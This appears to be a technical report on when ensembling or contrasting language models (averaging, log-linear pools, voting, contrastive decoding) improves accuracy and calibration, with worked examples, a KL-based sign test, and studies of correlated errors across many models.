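# Combining and contrasting the outputs of language models: when it improves reliability and when it amplifies errors

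## What it means to combine or contrast language models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers often run two or more of them on the same problem. They can combine the outputs by averaging or multiplying the models' probabilities, or by letting each model answer and counting votes. They can also contrast a strong model with a weak one by subtracting the weak model's scores from the strong model's, so that a high score from the weak model counts against an answer. The best-known contrastive method is contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022).

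Both approaches use extra computation to reduce mistakes, but either can do worse than the better model alone. The outcome depends mostly on how the models' errors relate to each other. Combining helps when the models make mistakes in different places, while contrasting requires a weak model that makes the strong model's mistakes in a more pronounced form.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each position it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, so a function named softmax turns the whole set into probabilities:

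p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over all tokens u. The result is the next-token distribution, the probability the model gives each possible next token. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that a logit is the log of the probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, so only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

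Suppose that after the prompt "The capital of Australia is", only three tokens have any probability: Canberra 0.40, Sydney 0.50 and Melbourne 0.10. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) separates the model's output, which is the whole distribution, from the decision about which token to pick. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "Sydney" every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart landing at random on a line of length one, where each token occupies a segment as long as its probability, so the dart lands on Canberra about four times in ten. With either method, the program appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position.

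Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text over long stretches, because each choice makes the same choice more likely the next time. Developers normally still prefer it for reasoning problems, as O'Brien and Lewis (2023) note in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, because a single badly sampled token can spoil the rest of the argument.

Temperature, the usual control on sampling, divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. With T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.38, 0.60 and 0.02; with T = 2 they become 0.38, 0.43 and 0.19. The gaps widen or shrink but the order stays the same, so no temperature will make greedy decoding answer "Canberra". Adding a second model might, because its different logits can change the order.

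It is unsurprising that a model puts Sydney first, because training fits its probabilities to a body of text. Aboulalaâ points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the text, and typical continuations are often but not always true.

### One question and two models

Suppose a weaker model gives Canberra 0.10, Sydney 0.70 and Melbourne 0.20. It makes the same mistake as the first model, only more strongly.

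Averaging takes the mean for each token, which puts Canberra at 0.25. Multiplying takes the product for each token and then rescales so that the results sum to one: Canberra gets 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 out of a total of 0.41, or about 0.10. (Averaging the logits gives a close relative of the product, the log-linear pool.) Subtraction also works on logits. In the form that O'Brien and Lewis use, the new score of a token is

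(1 + β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit

where "expert" and "amateur" are Li and colleagues' names for the stronger and the weaker model, and β, the contrast strength, sets how much of the amateur to subtract. Written with probabilities, each token gets p(expert) × (p(expert) / p(amateur))^β before rescaling. A token gains when the expert gives it more probability than the amateur does. With β = 0.5, Canberra gets 0.40 × √4 = 0.80, Sydney gets 0.42 and Melbourne 0.07, and rescaling puts Canberra at 0.62.

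The second case replaces the weaker model with one that makes a different mistake and puts Canberra at 0.40, Sydney at 0.10 and Melbourne at 0.50. The table gives both cases, rounded to two decimal places.

| | Canberra (correct) | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second model, same mistake | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
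| Subtraction, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Second model, different mistake | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Subtraction, β = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

When the two models share the mistake, averaging and multiplying both keep it, and multiplying makes it much worse by raising Sydney's probability to 0.85, higher than either model gave it. Subtraction removes the mistake. When the models make different mistakes, averaging and multiplying both put Canberra first, although neither model does so alone, while subtraction raises Sydney to 0.72. Subtraction favours tokens to which the second model gives a low probability, and here the second model was right to give Sydney a low probability.

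Subtraction corrects a shared error only if the amateur puts more weight on it than the expert does. If the two models were identical, the ratio in the formula would be 1 for every token, leaving the expert's distribution unchanged. Li and colleagues give an example in which the expert assigns the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1 and puts significant weight on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which would repeat earlier words. Subtracting the amateur ranks "1961" first.

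This arithmetic assumes that both models split text into the same tokens. Many models do not, and Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that the token probabilities of such models cannot be combined directly. They also show that combining at every token differs from combining whole answers. In their example, they multiply the probabilities that one model gives to continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying token by token tends to favour phrases like "a great guy", whose first words are probable after either prompt, while multiplying the probabilities of complete continuations favours "Carl Sagan". Voting on final answers works even when models use different tokens, but it discards the probabilities.

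### What counts as better

Whether a scheme "works" depends on the measure, and four measures come up constantly.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the first model's 0.40 on Canberra gives a loss of 0.92, and the second model's 0.10, in the case where they share the mistake, gives a loss of 2.30. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Averaging probabilities never gives a higher loss than the mean of the two losses, which is 1.61 here. But it can still do clearly worse than the better model alone, as it does in this case, which limits how useful that guarantee is.

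KL divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) × log(q(v) / p(v))

The KL divergence, KL(q‖p), is the extra log loss from using p when q is true, and it is zero only when the two match. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses it to split a model's average log loss into a part that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and the KL divergence from the truth to the model. For example, if a sentence continues with one of two words equally often, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average log loss of 1.20. Of this, 0.69 is unavoidable and 0.51 is the KL divergence. The order of the arguments matters because KL(q‖p) is infinite if p gives zero probability to something that can happen under q, but stays finite if p only spreads some probability over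 things that never happen.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the top answer is correct. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success, so predictions made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*). A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token.

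These measures can move in different directions because log loss combines calibration error with refinement error, where refinement is the ability to tell cases apart (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Early Stopping*). Changing the temperature changes calibration error but not accuracy. A model that answers yes/no questions with 99.9% confidence every time and is right on 90% of them has a log loss of 0.69, about the same as answering "50%" to everything. A model that is right on only 80% of the questions, with 80% confidence, has a better log loss of 0.50. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) describes this problem in a fine-tuned model, which had high accuracy but poor log loss because it put nearly all its probability on one option.

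Combining forecasts can improve one measure of reliability while worsening another. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) construct an example in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* with two forecasters of a yes/no event, each of which always gives either 25% or 75%. All four pairs of forecasts are equally common. When both give 25% the event never happens, when both give 75% it always happens, and when they differ it happens half the time. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an accuracy of 75% and a log loss of 0.56. Averaging their forecasts leaves accuracy at 75% and lowers log loss to 0.49, but the average is not calibrated, because the event never happens when it is 25%. The average is therefore the better choice for minimizing log loss, but anyone who acts on the stated percentages needs to recalibrate it first.

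Calibration is a particular concern with current chat models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are mostly well calibrated on short question answering, but that the later training that turns them into assistants can break this calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work. An overconfident model has large gaps between its logits, so it can dominate a product or an average of logits even when it is no more accurate than the other models.

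### Independent mistakes and shared errors

The classical argument for asking several judges is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It applies to a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two assumptions: every judge has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's probability of being right increases with the (odd) number of judges and approaches 1.

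The gain from majority voting is large even for mediocre judges. If independent judges are each right 68% of the time, a majority of three is right 76% of the time, a majority of five 81%, and a majority of nine about 87%. When each judge is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. If nine judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time.

If nine identical judges are each right 68% of the time, their majority vote is also right 68% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes. Real groups usually fall between identical and independent judges. Suppose that every judge gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, and that on the rest each judge is right 85% of the time, independently. Each judge is still right on 68% of all questions, but the majority of nine is now right on just under 80%. Even a thousand judges could not exceed 80%,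 because none of them would answer the remaining fifth correctly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the independent case as the yardstick for panels of nine language models, each with an accuracy of around 68%.

Models that run separately do not necessarily err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that voters who never influence each other still err together if they rely on the same evidence or learned the same way of looking at a problem. Models that learned from much the same text are in a similar position, so their agreement can be misleading. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that disagreement among models reflects only the part of the error that averaging can remove, not the error that all the models share. Contrasting can reduce some of these shared errors, but only if the amateur model has them in a stronger form. *EpiCoDe* (2025) explains that the error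 remaining after subtraction depends on the correlation between the two models' errors, and that unrelated errors in the amateur add noise to the result.

This suggests an order of work for choosing a scheme. The first step is to run the candidate models on questions with known answers and record which questions each model gets wrong, as well as how many. The overlap in their errors then indicates whether to combine the models, contrast them, or use the best single model if neither condition holds. It makes sense to pick a rule and its settings only after that, and with one measure in mind, since a setting that lowers log loss may do nothing for accuracy. The last step is to test the gain on fresh questions against the best single model, because beating the average member is much easier.

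## One formula for combining and contrasting, and the test for which one helps

For two models that share a vocabulary, combining and contrasting are the same operation with a different sign. Write e(v) and a(v) for the probabilities that the expert and the amateur give to token v. Averaging the models' logits and subtracting one model's logits from the other's both produce a distribution of the form

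p(v) = e(v)^(1+β) × a(v)^(−β) / Z(β)

where Z(β), the normalizer, is the sum of e^(1+β) × a^(−β) over all tokens. At β = 0 the result is the expert alone, and at β = −1 it is the amateur alone. Values in between give the log-linear pool, with a share of −β for the amateur, so β = −0.5 weights the two models equally. Above zero the amateur's exponent turns negative and the formula becomes contrastive decoding. The exponents sum to one throughout, which leaves out the product of experts, where they sum to two. The linear pool, which averages probabilities instead of their logarithms, is also outside the family.

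Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, derive the formula from an optimization problem. Of all distributions p, this one minimizes (1+β) × KL(p‖e) − β × KL(p‖a). With a positive β, it stays close to the expert while moving away from the amateur. Their theorem covers any number of models and allows negative weights as long as the total stays positive, but it divides by that total, so their weights can look milder than they are. In one example they subtract 0.6 of a model prompted to write for adults from a model prompted to write for children. The weights 1 and −0.6 sum to 0.4, and dividing by 0.4 gives 2.5 and −1.5, so the example has β = 1.5. (*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* shows that the log-linear pool is optimal for one direction of the divergence and the linear pool for the other.)

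Two small examples illustrate the rest of the mathematics. In both, the next token is one of three, with true probabilities q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| | Shared error | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert e | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| Amateur a | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
| KL from the truth: expert | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| KL from the truth: amateur | 0.345 | 0.236 |
| KL from the truth: equal pool, β = −0.5 | 0.193 | 0.061 |
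| KL from the truth: contrast, β = 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.328 |

In the shared-error case, both models give the first token too little probability and the other two too much, and the amateur's error is larger on every token. Contrast removes three quarters of the expert's divergence, while the equal pool more than doubles it. In the separate-error case, the expert puts the probability missing from the first token on the second, and the amateur puts it on the third. Pooling partly cancels these errors and gives (0.56, 0.22, 0.22). Contrast gives (0.37, 0.59, 0.04), so greedy decoding would now pick the second token, which is right only 20% of the time. A plausibility threshold, which bars tokens with very low probability under the expert, would not prevent this, because the expert gives the second token a probability of 0.4.

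### What disagreement is worth

Heskes (1997), in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, worked out how good a log-linear pool is compared with its members. Suppose that several models p₁, p₂ and so on have weights wᵢ that sum to one. The log of the pool's probability for a token is then Σ wᵢ log pᵢ(v) − log Z. Inserting this into the definition of KL(q‖p), and using the fact that the weights sum to one, gives

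KL(q‖p) = Σ wᵢ KL(q‖pᵢ) − A, with A = −log Z

The first term is the weighted average of the members' divergences. Heskes calls A the ambiguity. If q is set equal to the pool, the left side is zero, so A = Σ wᵢ KL(p‖pᵢ), the average divergence between the pool and its members. A therefore measures how much the members disagree. With positive weights, A is never negative, because no KL divergence is, so the pool is always at least as good as its average member. The gain over that average grows as the members disagree more.

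As with averaged probabilities, the pool is not guaranteed to match the best model. In the shared-error case, the average divergence is 0.215 and the disagreement is only 0.022, so the pool's divergence is 0.193, much higher than the expert's. In the separate-error case, the average is 0.166 and the disagreement is 0.105, and the pool beats both models. With equal weights, the pool beats the expert when the disagreement is more than half the difference between the two models' divergences.

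Heskes required weights of zero or more but remarked that this was "not strictly necessary". He kept the restriction because it makes the weights easier to interpret and helps to prevent overfitting. The identity itself holds for any true distribution, as *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) restates it, and nothing in the algebra depends on the sign of the weights. Inserting the weights 1+β and −β gives

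KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖e) − β × [KL(q‖a) − KL(q‖e)] + log Z(β)

For a positive β, the middle term lowers the loss whenever the amateur is worse than the expert. However, log Z is now zero or positive, because Z is the expert's average of (e/a)^β, which is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality. Disagreement therefore raises the loss of a contrast, whereas it lowers the loss of a pool. With β = 0.5, the middle term lowers the loss by 0.130 in the shared-error case, and disagreement raises it by 0.066. In the separate-error case, the middle term lowers the loss by 0.069 and disagreement raises it by 0.300. The contrast then does worse than either model alone, so the guarantee for pools does not hold when a weight is negative.

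### The sign test

Anyone choosing between the two methods needs to know which way to move from β = 0. This depends on the slope of the loss at that point, and the last formula makes the slope easy to find. The middle term contributes KL(q‖e) − KL(q‖a). As for log Z, Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, use the standard result that its derivative is the average of log(e/a) under p. At β = 0 the distribution p is the expert, so this average is KL(e‖a). The slope is therefore

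KL(q‖e) + KL(e‖a) − KL(q‖a)

If the slope is negative, a small positive β lowers the loss. A little contrast helps exactly when

KL(q‖a) > KL(q‖e) + KL(e‖a)

If the inequality is reversed, mixing in a little of the amateur helps. In the shared-error case, the left side is 0.345 and the right side is 0.173, so the test predicts that contrast will help. In the separate-error case, the left side is 0.236 and the right side is 0.513, so the test predicts that mixing will help.

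The quantity is well known in other fields. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), a paper about pricing financial risk, calls it the Pythagorean defect of a triangle and traces the identity behind it to work from 1993. KL divergence behaves roughly like half a squared distance, so the sign of the defect shows whether the angle at one corner, here the expert, is acute or obtuse. If the angle is obtuse, the truth and the amateur lie on opposite sides of the expert, so moving away from the amateur leads towards the truth. If it is acute, a step towards the amateur brings the result closer to the truth. This holds even if the true distribution does not have the form of the models, because *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves a version of the identity for an arbitrary q. This report adds only the application to an expert and an amateur.

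Nobody knows q for real text, but the test does not require it. The unavoidable part of the log loss is the same for both models, so KL(q‖a) − KL(q‖e) equals the difference between their log losses. The condition for contrast becomes

amateur's log loss − expert's log loss > average KL(e‖a)

To apply the test, a developer runs both models over text with known continuations and records each model's log loss on the correct tokens. The developer also computes KL(e‖a) at every position from the two full distributions, which can be done without knowing the correct tokens.

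We can check the test against the earlier example of the Australian capital. The amateur that shares the expert's mistake has a log loss 1.39 higher than the expert's. This is well above the KL(e‖a) of 0.32, so the test favours contrast. The amateur that makes a different mistake has the same log loss as the expert. The difference of zero is below the KL(e‖a) of 0.64, so the test favours mixing.

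Contrasting therefore helps only if the amateur is worse than the expert by more than the divergence between them. If the amateur is as good as the expert on the data at hand, the left side is zero, and mixing helps whenever the two models differ at all.

### How far to go

The test shows whether to combine or contrast, but not how strongly. The second derivative of the loss with respect to β is the variance of log(e/a) under p, which cannot be negative, so the loss is convex. Unless the two models are identical, the loss has a single minimum and rises on both sides of it. In the shared-error case, the divergence falls from 0.085 at β = 0 to 0.022 at β = 0.5 and 0.001 at β = 1, then rises to 0.065 at β = 2 and 0.223 at β = 3. Above about β = 2.2, contrast is worse than the expert alone, even though the sign test favoured contrast.

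Accuracy can follow a similar curve, but it does not have to. O'Brien and Lewis tested a 65-billion-parameter expert on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The expert solved 51.0% of them without contrast, 57.7% at β = 0.25, 56.8% at β = 0.5 and 44.6% at β = 1.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, prove a more general result that identifies where the log loss is lowest. They multiply a model's probabilities by exp(αf), where f is any function of the text, and then rescale. If the average of f under the model differs from its average in real text, some α lowers the log loss, and at the best α the two averages match. With f = log(e/a) and α = β, this means that the best β for contrasting or mixing is the one at which log(e/a) has the same average under p as in real text. At the best α, the loss falls by at least the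 squared initial gap between the averages divided by twice an upper bound on the variance of f. In the shared-error case, this guarantees an improvement of 0.070, and the actual improvement at the best β is 0.084.

A quick estimate is available too. Heskes observed that when the models are reasonably close together, the disagreement term is nearly quadratic in the weights. For two models this leads to

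best β ≈ D / S − 1/2

where D is the amateur's log loss minus the expert's, and S = KL(e‖a) + KL(a‖e). In the shared-error case the estimate is 1.01, which agrees with the exact value to two decimals. In the separate-error case it is −0.33, against an exact value of −0.34. That corresponds to a share of about one third for the amateur and a divergence of 0.050, somewhat better than the equal pool's 0.061. Real models can be much further apart than the quadratic approximation allows, so it makes sense to treat the estimate as a starting point and check a few values around it on held-out data.

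### The same test for errors in logits

The sign test can also be written in terms of how large the two models' errors are and how strongly they correlate, which makes it easier to see what kind of amateur to look for. Suppose that an ideal model has certain logits, that the expert's logits deviate from them by errors with standard deviation ε, and that the amateur's errors are k times as large. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of errors. (This is a correlation between errors in scores. It differs from the correlation between wrong answers, which requires only a record of which questions each model missed.)

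The formula adds (1+β) times the expert's error to −β times the amateur's. Relative to the expert's own error variance, the variance of the result is

V(β) = (1+β)² + β²k² − 2β(1+β)ρk

The slope at β = 0 is 2 − 2ρk. Contrast therefore helps when ρk > 1, and mixing helps when ρk < 1. The best setting is β = (ρk − 1) / (1 + k² − 2ρk).

This is an approximate form of the sign test. For small errors, KL(q‖p) is about half the variance of the logit errors, with each token weighted by its true probability. If we replace the three divergences in the sign test with these half-variances, the test simplifies to ρk > 1. In the shared-error case, ρ = 0.998 and k = 1.98, so the formula gives a best value of 1.01. In the separate-error case, ρ = −0.17 and k = 1.37, and the best value is −0.37.

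For an amateur whose errors are three times as large as the expert's, the formulas give these figures:

| Correlation ρ | Best β | Error variance at best β | Error variance at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A variance below 1 means an improvement on the expert alone. The threshold ρk > 1 requires only a correlation above one third, but it applies to very small amounts of contrast. At a fixed β the condition is stricter:

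ρ > (2 + β(1 + k²)) / (2(1 + β)k)

With k = 3, the correlation must exceed 0.45 at β = 0.1, 0.60 at β = 0.25 and 0.78 at β = 0.5. At β = 1, no correlation is high enough. The common setting of β = 0.5 therefore requires a fairly high correlation for such a pair. Mixing also helps little here. Even if the errors are uncorrelated, the best mixture gives the amateur a weight of 10% and reduces the variance by only a tenth.

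Statisticians have known the threshold for decades. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) discuss it for economic forecasts in *Too similar to combine?* and cite a 1969 paper for the formula. The less accurate of two forecasts should get a negative weight when their correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is the same condition as ρk > 1. They explain that highly correlated forecasts tend to be too high or too low together. If both are too low and the worse one is lower, the best guess lies above both. Lista (2016) gives the same rule for physics measurements in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*. The combined uncertainty is largest at the threshold, where the second measurement has zero weight, and shrinks as the correlation moves away in either direction.

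One of Radchenko and colleagues' examples is useful for choosing an amateur. If one forecast is the other plus independent noise, the two are correlated, possibly very highly, but the best weight for the noisier one is zero. Likewise, an amateur model that has all the expert's errors at their original size, plus unrelated errors of its own, has ρk = 1 exactly, so it is useless for both contrasting and mixing.

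### EpiCoDe's analysis and the cases between its extremes

*EpiCoDe* (2025) applied this kind of error analysis to contrastive decoding. Its method is for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a specific task, with little data. It extends the change in parameters between an early checkpoint and the final one to produce an "extrapolated" model. This model is the expert, and the final checkpoint is the amateur. The experiments covered four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and three tasks in Chinese: legal questions, school mathematics and logical reasoning. Over ten training runs for each combination of model and task, average accuracy was 0.5 to 5.9 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned model's, and 117 of the 120 runs improved.

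The analysis assumes normally distributed logit errors with standard deviations ε and kε, and covers two cases. With perfectly correlated errors, the remaining error has standard deviation (1 − β(k − 1))ε, which the paper mistakenly calls a variance. With independent errors, the variance is (1+β)²ε² + β²k²ε², which is always larger than the expert's. These cases correspond to ρ = 1 and ρ = 0 in V(β). Real pairs of models presumably fall between them, where the formula for V(β) gives the threshold missing from the analysis.

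It also qualifies *EpiCoDe*'s conclusion that a larger k lowers the error when the models err alike, which would explain why earlier work found small amateurs useful. The error falls only until β(k − 1) reaches 1. At β = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the errors cancel completely at k = 3. An amateur weaker than that overcorrects, and past k = 5 the result is worse than the expert alone.

The paper tested three amateurs against the same extrapolated expert. When the amateur was the model before fine-tuning, accuracy often fell below that of the fine-tuned model, especially in mathematics. The early checkpoint often added little or nothing to extrapolation alone, and the final checkpoint gave the best results throughout. The paper concludes that similar error patterns matter more than a large difference in ability. This fits the ρk condition, under which a large k cannot make up for a correlation near zero.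 The support is indirect, though, because the paper compares accuracies, not measured logit errors.

When the amateur is this close to the expert, with k and ρ both near 1, the best β is very sensitive to both values. With k = 1.1, it is −0.04 at a correlation of 0.90, 0.38 at 0.95 and 2.8 at 0.99. A small error in estimating the correlation can therefore lead to strong contrast when the expert's output should be left unchanged. Radchenko and colleagues found the same instability in economic forecasts. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which often helps by stabilizing the weights. But in tests on forecasts collected by the European Central Bank, allowing limited negative weights often did better still. The analogous precaution for contrastive decoding is to cap β at a modest value, however large the estimate is.

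Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, ran into a related problem when they tried to speed up contrastive decoding by approximating the expert and the amateur with small, fast models and applying the formula to those. The formula multiplies any error in the approximate expert by 1+β, and only the same error in the approximate amateur can offset this. Their approximations did worse as the contrast strength increased, and simply imitating the expert worked better at every strength they reported.

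### Where the test can mislead

The sign test is about log loss, which can improve for reasons unrelated to the amateur's knowledge. If the amateur gives every token the same probability, the formula reduces to p ∝ e^(1+β), which is the expert at a temperature of 1/(1+β). Contrast against such an amateur passes the test whenever the expert is underconfident, meaning that the average entropy of its predictions (the log loss it would have if they were correct) is higher than its actual log loss. Real amateurs are often flatter than the expert, so part of their effect may be the same sharpening. In the shared-error case, for example, applying a temperature of 0.45 to the expert alone reduces its divergence to 0.002, nearly as good as the 0.001 from the best contrast, without a second model. A sensible precaution is to fit the expert's temperature first and run the sign test on the adjusted expert.

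Like any change of temperature, this sharpening does not affect accuracy under greedy decoding. In the shared-error case, the first token is the expert's top choice before and after contrast. The test cannot show whether contrast changes any top choice, or whether such a change makes the output more or less accurate, so developers have to measure accuracy separately.

Using a single β for every context is also a limitation. The test averages over positions, which can hide the fact that some benefit from mixing and others from contrast. Suppose that half of all positions look like the shared-error case and half like the separate-error case. The expert's average divergence is 0.091. The test favours mixing, but the best single value, β = −0.11, only reduces the divergence to 0.088. Choosing the best β separately for the two kinds of position would reduce it to 0.025. The effect of contrast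 is probably uneven in practice as well. Across 24 combinations of models, tasks and contrast strengths, Liu and colleagues found that the expert's and the amateur's log probabilities for the token ranked first by contrastive decoding differed by less than 1 at 81% of positions. A minority of positions with large differences may therefore account for much of the result, so running the test separately on each type of task is worthwhile.

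Finally, the test needs labelled data that resembles the intended use. For ordinary text, the next token serves as the label. For reasoning problems, a reference solution can provide the labels, but a correct solution in different words would count as an error. Even suitable reference text covers only contexts that people wrote, whereas in use a model continues its own output. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. In its own long generations, the corresponding figure rose to 61.2. A β that lowers the log loss on reference text may therefore work less well hundreds of tokens into a generated answer, and only a test on complete outputs can detect this.

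## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

The sign test needs complete next-token distributions over a shared vocabulary, which many commercial models do not provide. Final answers are always available, and they are more direct evidence for choosing between a vote and a single model. A table of these answers has one row per model and one column per question, and each cell holds the model's answer and whether it was right. Three statistics computed from this table describe how far the models share their mistakes. They can support different conclusions, so it matters which one a paper reports.

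### Three statistics from one table

Error correlation compares two models' records of right and wrong answers. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it for two models that check the same claims. (This ρ is not the correlation between logit errors from the previous section.) The first term is the overlap that independent mistakes would produce. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models are both wrong on 0.5% of questions. The overlap can never exceed 5%, because the better model is wrong no more often than that.

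Suppose that two such models are both wrong on the same 3% of questions. The second model then repeats three fifths of the better model's mistakes, but the correlation is only 0.38, which looks low because these error rates cap it at 0.69. Correlations are therefore hard to compare between pairs with different error rates, so Gorbett and colleagues divide each one by its cap, which gives 0.56 here.

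Agreement when both are wrong measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both miss. This matters for voting because if three of five models give three different wrong answers, the two correct votes still win a plurality, but if the three give the same wrong answer, it wins. The statistic should be compared with a chance baseline, since two models that pick at random among three wrong options agree a third of the time. It also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

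The all-wrong rate is the share of questions on which every model in the group is wrong. It limits how much choosing among the models' answers can improve accuracy. However, it does not distinguish a question that only one of five models gets right from one that all five get right, so it cannot predict the result of a vote.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of agreement between models. It uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, and 60% of the time on HELM, where all have four. Random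 choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict.

A shared developer or design accounts for part of this agreement. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added 2.2 points. Some overlaps have no known cause. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a link between them.

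Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. In the fitted regression, when two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average both miss a question, they give the same wrong answer 13.6 percentage points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face the figure is 5.0 points. This suggests that better models make more similar mistakes, but part of the effect depends on the statistic used. Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models give the same wrong answer among all questions that at least one of them missed, including those where one model was right and could have corrected the other. By this measure, the same increase in accuracy adds 8.0 points on HELM and 2.2 on Hugging Face.

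The questions themselves could also explain some of the remaining agreement on wrong answers. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially plausible or nearly right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

The same paper illustrates the effect of such overlap in a larger group with a simulated job market, in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. With 20 firms using 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable, but pairwise figures alone would not have shown how many people every model rejected.

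### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, takes up this group-level question. The paper considers schemes whose output is always one of the models' own answers. These include a router, which picks a model for each question, and a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one when the first seems unsure. They also include every kind of vote. If all the models are wrong, any such scheme is wrong too, so

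accuracy ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate

largest possible gain = share of questions the best model misses − all-wrong rate

The limit does not apply to contrastive decoding or to averaging probabilities. Both can produce an answer that neither model would have given alone, as they did in the example of the Australian capital.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the all-wrong rate once there are three or more models. The proof uses two groups of three models. In both groups each model is wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The groups differ only in how the mistakes line up:

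| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two wrong | 75% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 25% |
| Best possible accuracy from choosing an answer | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote on yes/no questions | 25% | 75% |

The last row follows from the same numbers, and it shows that the all-wrong rate can also mislead. Group A has the higher ceiling, but its vote is much less accurate. Group A would be better for a router that could pick the right model for each question, and group B is better when the answers can only be combined by voting.

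### What 67 models got wrong together

Real models may have more joint failures than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

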